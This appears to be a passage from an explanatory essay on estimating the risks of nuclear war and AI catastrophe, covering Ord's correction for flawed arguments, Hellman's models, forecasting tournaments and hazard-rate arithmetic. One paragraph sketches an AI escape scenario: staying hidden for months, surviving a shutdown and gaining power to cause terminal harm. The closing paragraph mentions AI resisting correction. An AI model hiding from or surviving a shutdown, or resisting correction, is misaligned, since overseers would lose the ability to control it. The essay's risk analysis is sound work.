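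An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as one guide to how often this happens. A statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common, since many never lead to a retraction.

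The correction works differently for nuclear war, where the estimates are larger and the models much less reliable. The bottom of Hellman's 2008 range is 0.02% a year. If there is a 20% chance that his model misses an important route to war, and the true risk in that case is 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.22%, eleven times as high. If the original estimate were 2%, the same correction would lower it slightly, to 1.8%. Very low estimates therefore warrant more suspicion than moderate ones.

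According to Ord and colleagues, a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. This is their answer to the objection that the doubt never ends because the correction might also be wrong. But the models of nuclear war are not very independent of each other. Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the frequency of crises from Hellman, and Baum and Barrett worked on both of the later models.

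### The National Academies' verdict

In 2008, Hellman called for leading scientific bodies to study how often deterrence might fail. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, his call eventually led Congress to order a study. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), gives no probability, because the committee's task was to assess the methods.

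The committee found little direct evidence for estimating how likely nuclear war is. For parts of the problem, analysts often have only expert judgement to rely on, and experts have their own biases. The committee listed nine methods, including game theory and order-of-magnitude estimates like Hellman's, and considered each better suited to some purposes than others. It also said it was unclear how relevant an overall estimate was to policy when the uncertainties were so large.

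It was more positive about narrower questions, such as comparing two policies, which can be more useful to a decision-maker than knowing the total risk and easier to explain. In the false-alarm model, for example, the median estimate falls from 0.9% a year to 0.3% if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders longer to check a warning. That measure would probably still help even if the 0.9% figure were badly wrong. The physicist James Scouras, who reviewed several methods in *Reflections*, likewise concluded that none is enough by itself and that analysts have to combine what each offers.

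### What the methods can use for AI

Laplace's rule needs a record, and there is none yet for rivalry between states that have AGI. Without one, the rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first period, whether that period is a year or a day. After one safe year, the estimate for the next year is 33% if the analyst counts in years and 50% if the analyst counts in days. The choice of unit barely changes the nuclear estimate, because 77 years is a long record. Sevilla and Erdil offer a correction for the choice of unit in *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule*, but no formula can estimate the rate of catastrophe from a record that doesn't exist yet.

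A count of the safe years since companies began competing over large language models is poor evidence about the risk in years with stronger systems. The AI systems of 2022 and 2026 differ so much that these years are not repeated trials of the same thing.

Near misses are more promising, because AI incidents have left detailed records. An analyst could treat the attack on Hugging Face as the first step in a chain like Hellman's. The later steps might be staying hidden for months, surviving a shutdown and gaining the power to do terminal harm. If such escapes happen twice a year and each of the three later steps has a 10% chance, the estimated risk is 0.2% a year. Lowering each chance to 1% cuts the estimate to 0.0002%, a thousand times less. Nobody has observed any of the later steps, and each new generation of AI could change their probabilities.

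The nuclear models can include AI more directly, since they already contain the quantities it would affect. AI might change how often false alarms occur, how long leaders have to check them and how readily leaders believe them. Decision time was among the inputs that most affected Barrett and colleagues' results.

Hellman suggests using war games to estimate the odds of steps that have never happened. In 2018 an American general, John Hyten, described an exercise that ended in global nuclear war. Simulations with language models could in principle fill similar gaps. But nuclear use was common in Payne's tournament and rare in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, so the estimate would depend largely on which experiment was used.

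Forecasters can also help with narrower questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus to estimate how likely particular confidence-building measures are to succeed. Questions like these will have answers within a few years, so later forecasts can improve on earlier ones.

### If AI doubled the danger

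Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year without AI, and that AI doubles it to 2% for 20 years by speeding up decisions and making weapons less secure. The chance of war over that period would rise from 18% (1 − 0.99^20) to 33% (1 − 0.98^20). AI would add 15 percentage points to the risk of a nuclear war, though not necessarily to the risk of a terminal one. At the superforecasters' rate of about 0.05% a year, the same doubling would raise the 20-year risk only from 1% to 2%. A relative estimate is enough to show that a policy helps, but deciding how much to sacrifice for it also requires some idea of the total risk.

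The example assumes that the hazard jumps once and then stays still. If the hazard changes, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ),

where each *r* is the hazard for one year. If it starts at 1% and doubles every five years, the risk over 20 years is about 65%. If it starts at 1% and halves every five years, the risk is about 7%. Both futures look the same in the first year, and a record from before the change cannot show which one has begun.

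Hellman used a constant rate even though he thought the worst month of the Cuban crisis contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He had no way to predict when such months would come again. A constant rate is reasonable for a danger that rises and falls around a stable average, but it is a poor assumption for AI, whose capabilities have grown quickly and whose safeguards may or may not keep up.

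### Forecasts of both dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about AI and nuclear war in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on each danger. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives median answers, together with the institute's later nuclear study and the 2023 survey of AI experts:

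| Who and when | Outcome | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | Not asked |
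| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | Not asked |
| AI experts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Not asked | 5% |

Both groups in the tournament thought AI several times more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts were much more worried than the superforecasters, perhaps because they knew more, or because people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

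The nuclear estimates are also hard to reconcile. The superforecasters' 4% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% a year for a war that kills at least 800 million people. In 2024, another group of superforecasters gave estimates that imply the same yearly rate for a war that kills at least 10 million, which should be considerably more likely. The groups may have disagreed, or the first may have expected the danger to grow later in the century, but the matching rates suggest that such estimates are accurate to within a factor of several at best.

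The AI estimates have become outdated faster. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released. On average, its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. People who underestimated the speed of progress may also have underestimated the danger, though faster progress does not by itself make AI harder to control.

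These estimates are weak, but they are high enough to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that risk managers often have to rely on contested expert judgement. It is replying to critics who sometimes object that arguments about extinction would justify any precaution against a large enough disaster, however improbable. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a thousand times Compton's reported limit. A small chance of an error in the reasoning would barely change a figure that large, but a mistaken view of what AI will become could change it completely.

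The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI. AI may be overhyped, it may be a powerful but normal technology, or it may lead to autonomous systems that people cannot control. Suppose someone gives these views weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, and thinks the chance of extinction under each is zero, 0.1% and 10%. The total chance is 2.05%, and nearly all of it comes from the third view. Halving that view's weight, and moving the other 10 percentage points to the first two, would nearly halve the total. Evidence about whether AI can act independently, resist correction and speed up its own development would therefore improve the estimate far more than another survey of the same experts.
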